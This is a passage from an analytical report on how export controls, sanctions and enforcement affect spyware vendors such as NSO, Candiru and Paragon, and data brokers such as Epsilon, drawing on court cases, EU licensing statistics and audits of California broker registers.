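NSO's addition to the US Entity List in 2021 seems to have hurt it, though how much is unclear. A 2019 deal valued its parent at roughly $1 billion. In 2025, investors led by Robert Simonds, a Hollywood producer, agreed to buy NSO for several tens of millions of dollars, according to the Israeli business newspaper Calcalist. The figures are not strictly comparable. Lenders who had advanced about $500 million for an earlier buyout later transferred the company to Omri Lavie, one of its founders. The WhatsApp lawsuit may also have lowered the price. NSO's efforts to reverse the listing are a better sign of how much it hurt the company. NSO spent at least $7.6 million on lobbying in the United States between 2020 and 2024, well above the damages it now owes.

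Its new owners have kept up the effort. They appointed David Friedman, a former American ambassador to Israel, as chairman, and executives hope the sale will help get NSO off the Entity List, according to Kabri in *Former US ambassador to Israel named chair of spyware firm NSO Group*. The company's ownership, if not its engineering, is moving towards the United States, which blacklisted it. This resembles the firms in the entry model that settle in the strict country because its licence is worth having. But the Entity List covers only foreign parties, and Panagiotopoulos points out that a new American corporate structure could make the listing redundant, in which case NSO would have escaped the rule by moving to the United States.

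NSO says that Pegasus serves legitimate police and security work, that it doesn't know whom its customers target, and that it ends contracts when it learns of abuse. It also cites Israel's strict export licensing and its own human rights programme. Documents from the WhatsApp case suggest that NSO, not its customers, operated the spyware, which makes it harder to accept that the company didn't know who the targets were. Sources apparently close to NSO call its Entity listing "entirely political".

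### Candiru and Paragon

The US added Candiru, another Israeli vendor, to the Entity List on the same day as NSO. Between 2021 and 2024 Candiru hired a Washington law firm to get it off the list and to help it obtain goods under US export control. The second purpose suggests that the listing had cut it off from supplies it wanted. In April 2025 the American firm Integrity Partners bought Candiru for $30 million. The sale looks like an attempt to escape the restriction, and Calcalist described it as a way to "bypass US sanctions", according to Panagiotopoulos. Candiru, now called Saito Tech, was still on the list a year later, so the attempt may not have worked.

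This history does not establish that Candiru broke a law or that it chose Israel for its rules. Customers have used its technology against campaigners and other members of civil society around the world, but if Israel approved the sales, they belong in the same category as NSO's. Candiru did not reply to Panagiotopoulos's questions.

Paragon, also Israeli, tried to build its business on good conduct and promised to sell only to democracies. In 2019, while it was still developing its Graphite spyware, it hired WestExec Advisors, a consulting firm co-founded by the future secretary of state Antony Blinken, to help it write ethical commitments and plan its entry into American and European markets. In the entry model's terms, Paragon was investing in *r*, the lawful business that a firm stands to lose if it misbehaves. The investment brought results in 2024, when US Immigration and Customs Enforcement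 signed a $2 million contract with Paragon and, late in the year, AE Industrial Partners bought the company.

In the Italian scandal of early 2025, the targets of Paragon's spyware included journalists, activists and prominent business people, even though Italy met Paragon's test for a customer. Paragon responded by cutting ties with its Italian customers. A vendor indifferent to abuse would presumably have kept them, at least if it thought nobody else would mind. But Paragon had American contracts to protect, which gave it a good commercial reason to drop them, so the response does not reveal its motives. The motives may not matter much to a regulator, because the incentive has worked if the fear of losing American business makes a vendor drop an abusive customer.

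Paragon's promise did not work very well. The company screened buyers by type of government, but the risk also depends on which agency holds the spyware and who supervises it. The abuse came to light only after people had been hacked. Paragon also kept its American customers. Immigration and Customs Enforcement reactivated its contract in 2025 for use in drug trafficking cases. Paragon spent at least $380,000 on lobbying in Washington between 2023 and 2025.

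### Sorting the cases

| Vendor | Did it choose a country for its rules? | Court findings | Effect the history best fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intellexa | Apparently, in Cyprus | Four people convicted in Athens, under appeal | Selection |
| FinFisher | Perhaps, but the Turkish sale allegedly used Bulgaria as a disguise | None; four executives charged | Behaviour, if the charges are true |
| NSO Group | No, it sold under Israeli licences | Liable for hacking in the US, under appeal | Unclear; licensed sales reflect weak licensing |
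| Hacking Team | No sign of it | No convictions of executives | Unclear |
| Candiru | No sign of it | None known | Unclear |
| Paragon | No, it sought American customers | None known | Unclear |

Intellexa is the only one of the six vendors that both appears to have chosen weak enforcement and later had its leaders convicted. Selection explains this case better than a behaviour effect, mainly because Dilian seems to have chosen Cyprus to avoid a regulator. A behaviour effect is still arguable, since the Larnaca affair came eleven years after he arrived, and he may have learned how much he could get away with during a decade in a country where officials rarely interfered.

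FinFisher fits a behaviour effect because it stayed in a country with a clear rule and allegedly broke it. German law was strict on paper, but GFF argues that hardly anyone had enforced it against exporters of this kind, which makes the market loosely regulated in the sense used here. A vendor in that position can stay near its engineers and hide the sale instead of moving.

NSO's history is hard to interpret because the hacking judgment and the export licences concern different rules. Israeli officials may have approved a customer whose targets NSO then reached by breaking American law. More careful licensing in Israel might have prevented some of those attacks, or NSO might have used the same methods for fewer customers. The history of one firm under one licensing authority is not enough to determine which.

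The court findings in these histories all concern hacking and privacy. None concerns an illegal export, although export control is the main tool governments created to regulate this trade. WhatsApp and the Greek victims could start their cases from an infected phone, but the German prosecutors had to establish which company had sold what to whom, through which country, and whether it had a licence. A researcher who counted only export convictions would find no rule-breaking firm among these six vendors.

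## Export licences, penalties and the effect of tighter rules

Licensing offices' files could supply the comparison group that the vendor histories lack, but few governments let outsiders see them. Many publish detailed data on arms exports but not on dual-use goods, and Bromley and Maletta name Britain and Switzerland as the main exceptions. SIPRI's map shows 35 makers of surveillance tools in the United States, more than in any other country, but the published US figures cover only the largest categories of dual-use exports, so nobody can pick out spyware from them. A law passed in August 2025 requires the Bureau of Industry and Security to report to Congress every year on licence applications and enforcement, but the public will see only aggregate statistics.

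### Licences and refusals in the EU

EU member states together reported between 7 and 25 licences or applications a year from 2015 to 2022 for intrusion software, the category that covers spyware. In 2024, the latest year with figures, exporters made 320 applications to sell surveillance items of all kinds to 71 destinations, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026). Of these, 233 concerned telecommunications interception systems and only 18 concerned intrusion software.

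The table combines these figures with the earlier ones that Bromley and Maletta collected. The last column shows refusals as a share of all decisions, or of applications for 2022. A dash means neither publication has a figure.

| Year | Intrusion software | All surveillance items | Refusals | Share refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 7 licences | 115 licences | – | – |
| 2016 | 25 licences | 139 licences | 17 | 11% |
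| 2017 | 16 licences | 192 licences | 34 | 15% |
| 2018 | 13 licences | 160 licences | – | – |
| 2019 | 8 licences | 44 licences | 81 | 65% |
| 2020 | 10 licences | 37 licences | 32 | 46% |
| 2021 | 11 licences | 115 licences | 35 | 23% |
| 2022 | 20 applications | 288 applications | 37 | 13% |
| 2023 | – | 330 licences | 20 | 6% |
| 2024 | 18 applications | 293 licences | 13 | 4% |

In 2019 the authorities refused almost two applications for every one they approved, but by 2024 they approved more than 20 for each refusal. Officials may have become more lenient, or exporters may have learned which applications were likely to be refused and stopped submitting them. The mix of products also changed, since software for monitoring communications entered the figures in 2021 and accounted for 46 applications in 2024. The figures may also cover different countries in different years. Only 14 of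 the 27 member states supplied data on these exports for 2022, so a jump in the total may only mean that more governments supplied data.

The authorities seem to have refused exports of spyware at a higher rate than exports of other tools, at least in 2017, the only year for which Bromley and Maletta could break down the refusals. The authorities refused 13 requests to export intrusion software and granted 16, a refusal rate of 45 per cent. The rate for equipment that intercepts or jams mobile phones was 11 per cent.

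SIPRI's map shows 16 spyware makers in EU countries, so 18 applications in 2024 is about one per company. Some of those applications may not concern spyware, because governments appear to use the same category for advanced tools that test a network's defences. A company that rarely applies may have few foreign customers, may sell mostly within the EU, where it needs no licence for spyware, or may be exporting without permission. The totals are not broken down by company, so they cannot show which explanation is right.

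At least 15 companies in the EU supply digital forensics tools, yet member states reported only two applications to export them in 2021 and 2022 combined. Bromley and Maletta suggest that many of these products do not meet the technical thresholds in the control list. If so, their makers can lawfully export them without a licence.

The EU has a catch-all control for surveillance items that are not on its control list, but Bromley and Maletta found no report of anyone triggering it. The Commission issued guidance on the warning signs of misuse in October 2024. EU governments can also require licences in advance for certain unlisted items, and five had done so by October 2024. The same unlisted product may therefore need an export licence in one EU country but not in another.

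Later figures may show whether a change made in April 2025 has had any effect. Member states are now supposed to refuse a licence if there is a clear risk that the item will "facilitate" internal repression. The previous wording covered only items that the buyer might use to commit it. Hacking a dissident's phone usually makes repression easier without directly carrying it out, so refusals should rise if officials apply the new wording.

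### Why penalty counts mislead

Suppose two countries each have 100 firms, 20 of which break the rules. One country catches half of its offenders and the other catches a tenth. The first country records 10 offenders and the second records 2, so the country with better enforcement looks five times as bad.

Dividing offenders by inspections solves the problem if inspectors choose firms at random. On average, inspectors would catch 10 offenders in 50 inspections in the first country and 2 in 10 inspections in the second. Both countries would have 20 offenders per 100 inspections, which is the true rate. But inspectors often act on complaints. If the second country inspected only 4 firms, all after complaints, and caught 2, it would have 50 offenders per 100 inspections and would look worse than the first.

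The EU's enforcement figures can be misread in the same way. Reported infringements of its dual-use rules rose from 192 in 2023 to 270 in 2024, and penalties from 122 to 144. If exporters had committed 1,000 offences in each year, raising the detection rate from 19 to 27 per cent would have produced this rise in reported infringements. Member states also carried out 1,353 compliance audits in 2024, but the Commission does not say how they chose the companies or how many infringements the audits uncovered. All these figures cover every kind of dual-use export, including machine tools and nuclear equipment, so they provide almost no evidence about spyware firms.

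### Switzerland, 2013 to 2015

A change in the rules can provide a better test, but researchers cannot simply compare the number of offences before and after it, because a new rule creates new offences. For example, ten firms might sell lawfully to a certain government until their own country bans such sales. If eight then stop and two carry on, sales to that government fall by 80 per cent, while recorded offences rise from none to two. Researchers need to know how many firms left, how many complied and how many closed.

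Campaigners had criticised Gamma, the group that then included FinFisher, for selling surveillance tools from Britain to repressive governments. By 2013 Gamma had a sales office near Bern and had applied to SECO, the Swiss export authority, for licences to export its products from Switzerland, according to Privacy International's *Gamma attempting to export surveillance tech out of Switzerland*. If Gamma was looking for an easier regulator, Switzerland may have been the loosely regulated country at first.

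EDRi complained in *Has Switzerland become a center of spy technology exports* that SECO had no public list of surveillance licences, so outsiders could not find out which companies had tried to export malicious software or whether they had succeeded. After press reports and pressure from campaigners, the Swiss government announced a review and postponed decisions on pending applications. By March 2014 some applicants had withdrawn, and Privacy International reported that a Swiss newspaper had named Gamma as one of them.

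In May 2015 the Swiss government issued an ordinance on exports of equipment for monitoring the internet and mobile phones, according to Année Politique Suisse's *Ausfuhr und Vermittlung von Gütern zur Internet- und Mobilfunküberwachung*. It requires officials to refuse a licence if they have reason to believe that the final recipient will use the goods for repression. The withdrawals came 14 months before the ordinance, so it could have caused them only if companies expected it. Delay and bad publicity are more likely causes.

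The withdrawals also make refusals a poor measure of strictness. In many countries an exporter can challenge a refusal in court, where the government may have to show how the sale would have contributed to a serious abuse. An official can avoid that challenge by delaying the decision, and if the applicant then withdraws, the statistics include no refusal.

Three other things changed at about the same time. The Wassenaar controls of December 2013 affected companies far beyond Switzerland. The planned sales had become publicly controversial. In January 2015, the Swiss information commissioner forced the government to publish its surveillance export licences, with their costs and destinations, as Page (2015) reported. A comparison of known Swiss sales before and after that date would mostly show the effect of this disclosure.

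The firms can be counted only roughly. FinFisher reportedly left Switzerland, while several other companies with a Swiss presence stayed or were not reported to have moved. Privacy International listed Dreamlab, NeoSoft and Elaman alongside Gamma, and NeoSoft was still pursuing its Bangladeshi sale in the summer of 2014. None of these accounts mentions a company that closed. It is also uncertain whether Gamma's withdrawn application was for spyware, because SECO had not said what the applicants wanted to export.

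SIPRI's map shows six makers of surveillance tools in Switzerland in August 2025. All six made equipment for intercepting mobile phones, and none made spyware. This would fit with tighter control having driven out spyware makers and left the others in place, though nobody made a similar count in 2013 for comparison. Companies that build physical devices may find it harder to move than those that write software. They may also have reasons to stay, since one European maker of network surveillance systems said that export controls could bring it political and economic support from its government.

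FinFisher's reported departure therefore looks like selection, but there is little evidence that the worst firms left. Gamma had attracted more criticism than most of its competitors, but when it left, no court had found that it had broken a rule. NeoSoft, which stayed, later came closer to a conviction for its Swiss exports than Gamma did.

Switzerland's records have improved since then, but they still do not allow a proper comparison. SECO has published a quarterly list of individual export licences since 2015. The list does not name the applicants, according to a submission summarised in EDÖB's *Empfehlung vom 30. Januar 2025* (2025), a recommendation by the Swiss data protection commissioner. Researchers can see what was exported and where, but they cannot follow one exporter from year to year.

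### Israel's shorter list

In November 2021 the newspaper Calcalist reported that Israel's Defence Ministry had cut the number of countries to which Israeli companies could sell cyber products from 102 to 37. Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Mexico and Morocco were among those it removed. Israeli vendors had sold to some of these countries with official approval, and after the change similar sales could be an offence.

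The effect is hard to isolate because the United States put NSO Group and Candiru on its Entity List in the same month. Bromley and Maletta write that American controls and sanctions are widely credited with a significant impact on the companies they target. NSO's later troubles could therefore have come from losing customers, American suppliers or the confidence of its lenders. QuaDream, another Israeli vendor, was reportedly closing in April 2023, days after Citizen Lab and Microsoft published analyses of its spyware. That exposure explains the date of its closure better than a rule then 17 months old, although the rule may already have weakened the company.

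Not every firm left. Israel still had more spyware makers in 2025 than any other country on SIPRI's map, but there is no similar count from 2021, so we can't tell how many firms complied, moved or closed. Some moves also happened long before the change. Tal Dilian, for example, chose Cyprus in 2008.

The ministry could use its unpublished files to separate the explanations. It would need to know what share of each vendor's 2020 sales went to the 65 countries it removed from its list. If the shorter list caused the closures and moves, they should be concentrated among vendors that depended on those countries. Leaving out NSO and Candiru would remove the direct effect of the American listing. Even a law-abiding vendor has a reason to leave if it loses most of its customers, so the ministry would also have to check whether the vendors that moved had more warnings or licence breaches on file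 than equally dependent vendors that stayed.

### The Trenchant case

Tighter rules for companies do not always prevent theft by their employees. Trenchant, a unit of the American defence contractor L3Harris, finds software flaws and develops exploits. Its general manager, Peter Williams, stole eight exploit components over three years and sold them to a Russian broker, although they were meant only for the US government and selected allies. He pleaded guilty in October 2025 to two counts of stealing trade secrets, and in February 2026 a federal judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison, according to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. The judge also ordered him to forfeit $1.3 million, cryptocurrency, a house and luxury goods.

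Williams signed several written contracts with the broker, which agreed to pay him for each sale and for continuing support. Prosecutors put the total price at up to $4 million. He admitted that his employer lost $35 million.

A background check would probably have favoured Williams, who had worked for Australia's signals intelligence agency from about 2007 to the mid-2010s, according to *Peter Williams, Ex-ASD, Pleads Guilty to Selling Eight Exploits to Russia* (Uren, 2025). He then joined Linchpin Labs, one of the companies that became Trenchant. He did not move to a loosely regulated country or set up a company in one, so his case does not fit the usual picture of selection. Trenchant was his victim, so it does not count as a rule-breaking firm.

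A loosely regulated market elsewhere still mattered, because the buyer came from it. In the entry model, the broker raised *b*, the gain from an illegal sale, for someone working under strict rules. Anyone comparing the two countries' court records would count the crime against the United States, where the seller was caught, and nothing against Russia, where the tools went.

On the day of the sentence, the US government sanctioned the Russian broker Operation Zero and its head, Sergey Zelenyuk. The Treasury said the firm had resold the stolen tools to "at least one unauthorized user", according to Nextgov's *Treasury sanctions Russian firm said to have stolen and sold US* (2026). The State Department also sanctioned an affiliated company in the United Arab Emirates. This was the first use of a law against the theft of American trade secrets, according to King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions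 Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026).

Operation Zero advertises that it resells exploits to customers including the Russian government. This may well be legal in Russia, and no court has tried Operation Zero for its part in this deal. The group may be using its company in the Emirates for jurisdiction shopping, but it might equally be using it to reach banks and customers that a Russian company cannot easily deal with.

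Williams was convicted of stealing his employer's property, not of illegal export, and the court findings against NSO and Intellexa's executives were not for illegal exports either. Prosecutors found theft easier to prove, or at least sufficient for a conviction. The employer's $35 million loss gave it a strong reason to help them.

### Hackers for hire

Export licences work even less well against hackers for hire, who may not export any controlled product. Some countries have tried to close this gap. In 2015 Germany extended its controls to technical support for surveillance tools already exported. Switzerland requires companies that provide security services abroad to notify the authorities, and Bromley and Maletta think the law might cover hacking for a foreign state.

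In the newest dispute, two senators and a member of the House of Representatives asked the US Commerce Department on 9 September 2026 to put several Indian companies on the Entity List. Their letter (U.S. Senate, 2026) names BellTroX, CyberRoot, the company formerly called Appin Technology and two of that company's subsidiaries. The lawmakers allege that Indian hacking groups have spied on American citizens and businesses for more than fifteen years, and that the targets included over 1,000 lawyers at major firms.

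Chris Sanders of Reuters reported that executives at all three companies have denied wrongdoing. An association that says it represents former Appin students is suing Reuters in India, accusing it of damaging the reputations of training centres and their students. Reuters disputes the accusation.

The lawmakers rely on investigations by Reuters and Citizen Lab, and they say that American prosecutors have indicted one of the hackers. An indictment is not a conviction, so this evidence does not establish that the companies are rule-breaking firms in the strict sense. Journalists and technology companies have reached similar conclusions about the companies over several years, which makes the allegations more credible, although some later reports may have drawn on earlier ones.

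Appin's history also shows how a company can affect its own chance of detection. An Indian court ordered Reuters to take down its investigation of Appin, but Reuters eventually persuaded the court to reverse the order and put the story back online, according to Masnick (2026), in *Lawmakers Ask Lutnick To Blacklist Appin*. By then other publications had given in to similar demands, and Lawfare's article was still redacted two years after the Reuters story returned. Appin Technology has also changed its name to Sunkissed Organic Farms. If such lawsuits succeed more often in one country than in others, its companies will appear better behaved than they are.

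If the Commerce Department agrees to the request, the listing would restrict these companies' access to American software, cloud services and security tools. American clients could still hire them, and that business may matter most to the companies. Reuters reported in 2022 that Western lawyers and private investigators often used BellTroX and CyberRoot to spy on opponents in legal disputes.

European sanctions can restrict the customers of hacking companies as well as the companies themselves. In March 2026 the EU sanctioned the Chinese companies Anxun and Integrity Technology, which it accuses of providing hacking services or helping with attacks. Meijer (2026) reported that EU citizens and companies may no longer make funds available to them, so any European client who pays them for a hack now commits an offence, wherever the hackers are based. China's foreign ministry opposed the sanctions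 and urged the EU to correct its "erroneous approach".

The number of firms listed or sanctioned also depends on how active and willing officials are, so it is a poor measure of how many firms break the rules. When an agency lists fewer companies, vendors look more law-abiding. In the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Presses Trump Administration* (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren accused the Bureau of Industry and Security in July 2026 of having "failed to meaningfully update the Entity List". Warren is a political opponent of the administration, and the bureau has since issued new rules on chips.

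Governments can also take names off a list. In December 2025, the Treasury lifted its sanctions on three people linked to Intellexa. A U.S. Senate (2026) letter of 13 February expressed "deep concern" and asked for a briefing on the decision. A researcher who measured the spyware trade by counting sanctioned people would have recorded an improvement in December, two months before a Greek court convicted one of the three.

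## Audits and enforcement in the trade in personal data

Nobody has a complete list of spyware vendors, but several American states require data brokers to register. Researchers can therefore write to every company on a list, or approach some as customers, without waiting for a leak or scandal, so their results cover ordinary firms as well as notorious ones.

### From app to buyer

The trade often starts with a phone app. Its developer may include a software development kit, a package of another company's code that can send that company the phone's location. Advertising auctions are another source, because an app selling ad space sends details about its user to many potential bidders. *Data Brokers and the Sale of Military Data* (Sherman, 2024) includes a diagram that traces the data from these sources to brokers, and from them to insurers, banks, advertisers, police forces, criminals and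 perhaps foreign governments.

*Accuracy of Data Broker Registration Information* (2026), by California's privacy regulator, CalPrivacy, describes a hypothetical but typical sale. A broker's code in other companies' apps collects people's locations and matches them to shops within 500 feet. The shops then buy the names and contact details of people who have been nearby. Brokers can also get data from products people have bought. *Privacy Without Remedy* (Gueorguieva, King and colleagues, 2026) reports that General Motors sold its customers' driving data to two brokers without the customers' consent, and that the brokers turned it into risk scores for car insurers. Some drivers then paid more for insurance or could not get it.

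CyberScoop's *Many data brokers aren't registering across state lines, privacy groups say* points out that the federal government has no legal definition of a data broker. Separate federal laws cover credit reports, medical records and some financial data, but a list of people who own motorcycles or pass a certain shop may not be covered by any of them. In December 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed treating many brokers as credit reporting agencies, which would have limited whom they could sell to. It withdrew the proposal in May 2025. The Financial Technology Association, a trade group, had argued that the rule would make it harder for financial firms to detect fraud.

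Since April 2025 the Justice Department has banned American firms from selling large sets of sensitive personal data to buyers in, or controlled from, six countries, including China, Russia and Iran. A set of precise locations counts as large if it covers more than 1,000 devices. The ban applies to sets of any size if they are marketed as being about current or recent government employees, including soldiers. Firms may still sell to other foreign buyers if the contract forbids resale to the six countries, and the ban does not affect most sales within the United States.

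States have filled part of the gap. California, Texas, Oregon and Vermont require data brokers to register. New Jersey's broader law, in effect since June 2026, also bans sales of sensitive data. The state's regulators have postponed registration until spring and will consider complaints that the ban is unclear, according to Law360's *NJ Delays Registry Aspect Of Newly Enacted Data Broker Law*.

California's Delete Act of 2023 also lets residents have brokers delete their data. Brokers must register by 31 January each year and disclose whether they have shared data with governments, police forces, AI developers or buyers in four foreign countries. Since 1 August 2026 they have had to process deletion requests that residents make through a single state website. More than 300,000 people were due to have data deleted, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *California's Delete Act forces brokers to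 erase personal data starting Aug. 1* (2026). That is less than 1 per cent of the state's population. If a broker ignores a request, the resident can complain to CalPrivacy but generally can't sue.

### Brokers missing from the registers

EFF, a digital rights group whose full name is the Electronic Frontier Foundation, compared the four states' registers in April 2025 with the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, a consumer group. They found 750 companies that had registered in at least one state. Many were missing from the other registers:

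| State | Companies missing from its register | Share of the 750 |
|---|---|---|
| California | 291 | 39% |
| Vermont | 309 | 41% |
| Oregon | 475 | 63% |
| Texas | 524 | 70% |

These gaps do not prove that anyone broke the law, as EFF acknowledges. A broker that deals only in Texans' data does not have to register in California. Another may have left the business since it last registered, and the states define brokers slightly differently. The registers can also contain errors. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse and EFF's letter to Vermont's attorney general, *Analysis Report of Data Broker Registration Gaps* (2025), listed 309 apparently missing brokers, but one of them, InfoPay, had registered that January.

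The comparison is also a poor test of selection, because these laws depend on whose data a broker sells. A broker that leaves California but keeps selling Californians' data must still register there. If some of the missing brokers are breaking the law, the more likely reason is that they expect nobody to notice.

In California in 2025, registering as a data broker cost $6,600 a year, and the fine for failing to register was $200 a day, or $73,000 for a full year. A broker caught after a year off the register would owe both the fee and the fine. On those amounts alone, the gamble of not registering would pay only if the chance of getting caught were below about 8 per cent. The real threshold is higher, because registration also brings deletion requests, which cost money to handle and leave the broker with less to sell.

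The worst brokers may not have registered anywhere, in which case they would not be among the 750.

### Asking every broker for its file

Californians have the right to ask a company what data it holds about them, and the company normally has 45 days to answer. van Kempen, Bagayatkar and colleagues (2025), in *Consumer Beware! Exploring Data Brokers' CCPA Compliance*, tested whether data brokers obey this rule. One of the researchers, a California resident, worked through all 543 entries on the state's register over about seven months. The team removed duplicates and brokers it could not properly contact, which left 454. Of these, 195 (43 per cent) never answered, including two of the three big American credit bureaus, and another 5 per cent answered late.

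The true failure rate may be a little higher. The count excludes 29 brokers that made a valid request impossible, for example because their websites were down or their email addresses did not work. Counting those as failures would raise the rate to 46 per cent. But all the requests came from one person, and some emails may not have arrived. Federal credit and finance laws also override some of California's rules, which may partly explain why the credit bureaus did not respond.

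Even so, this is better evidence than a list of scandals, because every broker in the study faced the same test. But the results cover only registered brokers, and unregistered ones are probably worse.

The study also allows a rough test of whether less law-abiding brokers settle in particular places. California had 93 of the 454 brokers, more than any other state, and only 25 were abroad. Response rates were 58 per cent in California, 57 per cent in the United States as a whole and 60 per cent abroad. A broker's location therefore barely predicts whether it will answer, and California has not driven brokers away despite having the strictest access rules of any state.

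Brokers compared badly with companies that have their own customers. In a 2023 study that van Kempen and colleagues cite, 81 per cent of smartphone app developers answered similar requests under the same law. An app developer may lose a user by ignoring a request, but a broker has no customer relationship with the person making it. In the entry model this means a low *r*, which would make an ordinary firm behave worse as a broker. But people who don't mind complaints may also be more likely to become brokers, and the two studies used different methods.

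Some failures look more like neglect than planning. Brokers with an online request form answered 72 per cent of the time, compared with 42 per cent for those that took requests by email. Some staff who answered the phone had never heard of the law.

### Rules without a fine

The second audit of California's register covered brokers' duty to publish on their websites, by 1 July 2025, how many privacy requests of each of five kinds they had received. Gueorguieva and colleagues checked the sites of all 522 registered brokers before the deadline and again at least 45 days after it. Only 9 per cent had published everything required, and 45 per cent had published nothing. Brokers face a daily fine for failing to register but no penalty for failing to publish these figures. *F* in the entry condition is therefore zero, and a broker loses nothing by ignoring the rule unless it has scruples about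 doing so or its customers object.

More brokers published figures after the deadline than before it. The same firms were compared both times, so the improvement came from changes in their behaviour, not from bad brokers leaving the market. It was too small to suggest that a deadline alone is enough.

The evidence slightly supports the idea that marginal firms are the problem. Brokers that belonged to a larger company were more likely to publish something. Brokers that published nothing averaged 391 employees, compared with 1,661 for the rest, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the researchers could match only 239 brokers to business records.

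The researchers also tested how 250 of the brokers handled requests. After adjusting the sample to represent the whole register, they estimated that 43 per cent of brokers did not let people use all their rights, and that 37 per cent demanded proof of identity from people who wanted to stop the sale of their data or limit its use. The law forbids demanding proof of identity for these requests. In March 2026 CalPrivacy fined the carmaker Ford $375,703 for demanding it from people who wanted to stop sales.

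Brokers can defend identity checks as protection against impostors, but this argument applies mainly to requests to see data. Impostors are a real danger when a company sends out personal files. One broker in the Irvine study sent the researcher seven of the eight characters of a housemate's driving licence number. A request to stop selling data does not ask the company to disclose anything, so an impostor would gain little from it. The checks can also create risks. Six brokers required the researcher's full Social Security number for an access request, and four of those never answered.

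Some brokers are hard to identify. Gueorguieva and colleagues found companies in different states with identical privacy policies or contact details but no acknowledged connection. A regulator that penalises one may not realise it should look at the other, a problem that also arises with renamed spyware vendors.

### Buying soldiers' data

To learn how data brokers treat suspicious customers, researchers have to try to buy data from them. Sherman, Barton and colleagues (2023) did this at Duke University for *Data Brokers and the Sale of Data on U.S. Military Personnel*, with funding from the US Military Academy at West Point. They approached 12 American brokers from a vaguely named American web address and bought data from three. All three sold to them again when they used a web address ending in ".asia" and an internet connection that appeared to be in Singapore.

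| Broker | Price per person, American address | Price per person, Asian address | Checks on the American buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broker 3 | $0.20 for contact details, about $0.22 with health conditions | $0.32 | Asked for a sample of the planned mailing, then dropped the request |
| Broker 4 | $0.125 | $0.12 | Offered to skip an identity check if the buyer paid by wire |
| Broker 6 | $0.21, including religion, net worth and credit rating | $0.25 | None beyond payment and address details |

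A list of 5,000 people cost the Asian buyer between $600 and $1,600. Broker 6's list covered people around bases including Fort Bragg and Quantico, and gave the number and ages of their children.

The sellers may have had slightly more reassurance than the table suggests. Duke made the wire payments in its own name, and the Asian website mentioned the university, although the researchers had no evidence that any seller had visited the site. The sales appear to have been legal at the time, so they do not make the three sellers rule-breaking firms. They took place before the Justice Department's ban, which even now does not automatically exclude a buyer in Singapore.

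Other brokers were more careful. One said it dealt only with verified companies, and another doubted that the buyer was a real organisation. A location broker refused to sell data from around military bases, schools and abortion clinics. The researchers picked the 12 brokers themselves, so the results cannot show how common such caution is. But they do show that firms under the same law set very different standards, so a buyer can look for a lenient one.

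The researchers lost interest in four of the brokers at least partly because their data seemed similar to what others were selling. A careful broker who turns down a buyer therefore loses a sale without protecting anyone if a competitor has much the same list. Thanassoulis's model implies more misconduct in such a market, though the Duke purchases do not test that prediction.

Two location brokers told the researchers that phone users had opted in to the collection and that the data was anonymous because it listed a device number instead of a name. One also said it would be easy to work out where people lived, even on a military base, from a device's home location. Leaving out names gives little protection once a buyer has someone's address.

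### Epsilon and the fraud lists

Large, established firms can break the rules too, not only small, marginal ones. The Department of Justice's *Marketing Company Agrees to Pay $150 Million for Facilitating Elder Fraud Schemes* describes Epsilon Data Management as "one of the largest marketing companies in the world". Its data business served about 2,000 clients at a time, and the company had no criminal history.

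From 2008 to 2017 a small unit of Epsilon sold data on more than 30 million Americans to people running postal frauds. The company admitted this in the Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2021). Some of the fraudsters told people they had won a prize and needed only to pay a fee to collect it. Others sold a supposed psychic's visions in mass-produced letters. Epsilon's staff called these clients "opportunistic" and their targets, many of them elderly, "opportunity seekers".

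Epsilon's staff knew they were dealing with fraudulent clients. They kept the psychic's business as a client for years and stopped only when a federal court banned it from mail fraud in 2014. They then used the business's list of victims to find targets for other fraudulent clients. In 2017 a prize scheme applied for data with a free email account, a private mailbox for an address and a company name less than 60 days old. It claimed to have more than 178,000 customers already. An employee noted these warning signs and told a colleague to limit how much the client could owe Epsilon, in case the scheme was shut down. Epsilon sold the scheme 5,000 names and later supplied another 24,000.

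Epsilon agreed to pay $150 million, including $127.5 million for victims. The government postponed the criminal charge on condition that the company cooperated and improved its controls, so it was not convicted. Epsilon still counts as a rule-breaking firm because it accepted responsibility for the crime and the facts behind it. The compensation scheme has returned $122 million to more than 200,000 people, according to the Department of Justice's *Epsilon Senior Executive and Sales Manager Both Sentenced for Selling Data*, or roughly $600 each.

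Epsilon's history fits a behaviour effect, in which loose regulation leads firms to break rules, better than selection, in which it attracts firms that already do. A regulator that checked Epsilon's record before letting it trade would have found nothing wrong. Epsilon broke an ordinary fraud law with severe penalties, but nobody enforced that law against the company for nine years, so its market was loosely regulated in practice.

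The Epsilon case also shows a weakness in the entry model, which treats a firm as a single decision-maker. The fraud unit brought in only about 1 per cent of Epsilon's revenue, so the company had a large lawful business to lose, and its *r* should have been high enough to deter it. But the salespeople earned commission on their sales and did not stand to lose the other 99 per cent. A large company may be no safer than a small one if its sales staff decide which customers to accept and nobody above them checks.

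Selection may still have operated inside the company. One manager helped to create the unit and oversaw it in various roles until 2017. Fraudsters who needed names had found a willing supplier. Egan and colleagues saw similar matching between stockbrokers and their employers.

Another marketing company, KBM Group, admitted selling lists to schemes similar to those Epsilon supplied, according to the Department of Justice's *Justice Department Recognizes World Elder Abuse Awareness Day*. These two large cases do not show that large firms are worse than small ones, because a company with 2,000 clients is more likely than one with 20 to have supplied some scheme that investigators later uncover. Epsilon's case does show that marginal firms are not the only ones that break the rules.

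### Location orders and the fines of 2026

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has no special law for data brokers, so it relies on a general ban on unfair and deceptive business practices. In 2024 it announced settlements with four companies that dealt in location data: X-Mode Social, InMarket, Gravy Analytics and Mobilewalla. The orders limit how the companies collect, use or sell that data. The FTC alleged that Mobilewalla had collected people's data from advertising auctions and kept it, even when it had not won the advertising space. General Motors later reached a settlement with the FTC that bars it from selling individual customers' data for five years.

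The four location companies settled without admitting the allegations, so the orders alone do not establish that they broke the rules. The orders also provide little evidence on whether the market attracts rule-breaking firms, because the commission chose which companies to pursue and did not compare their earlier records with those of other brokers.

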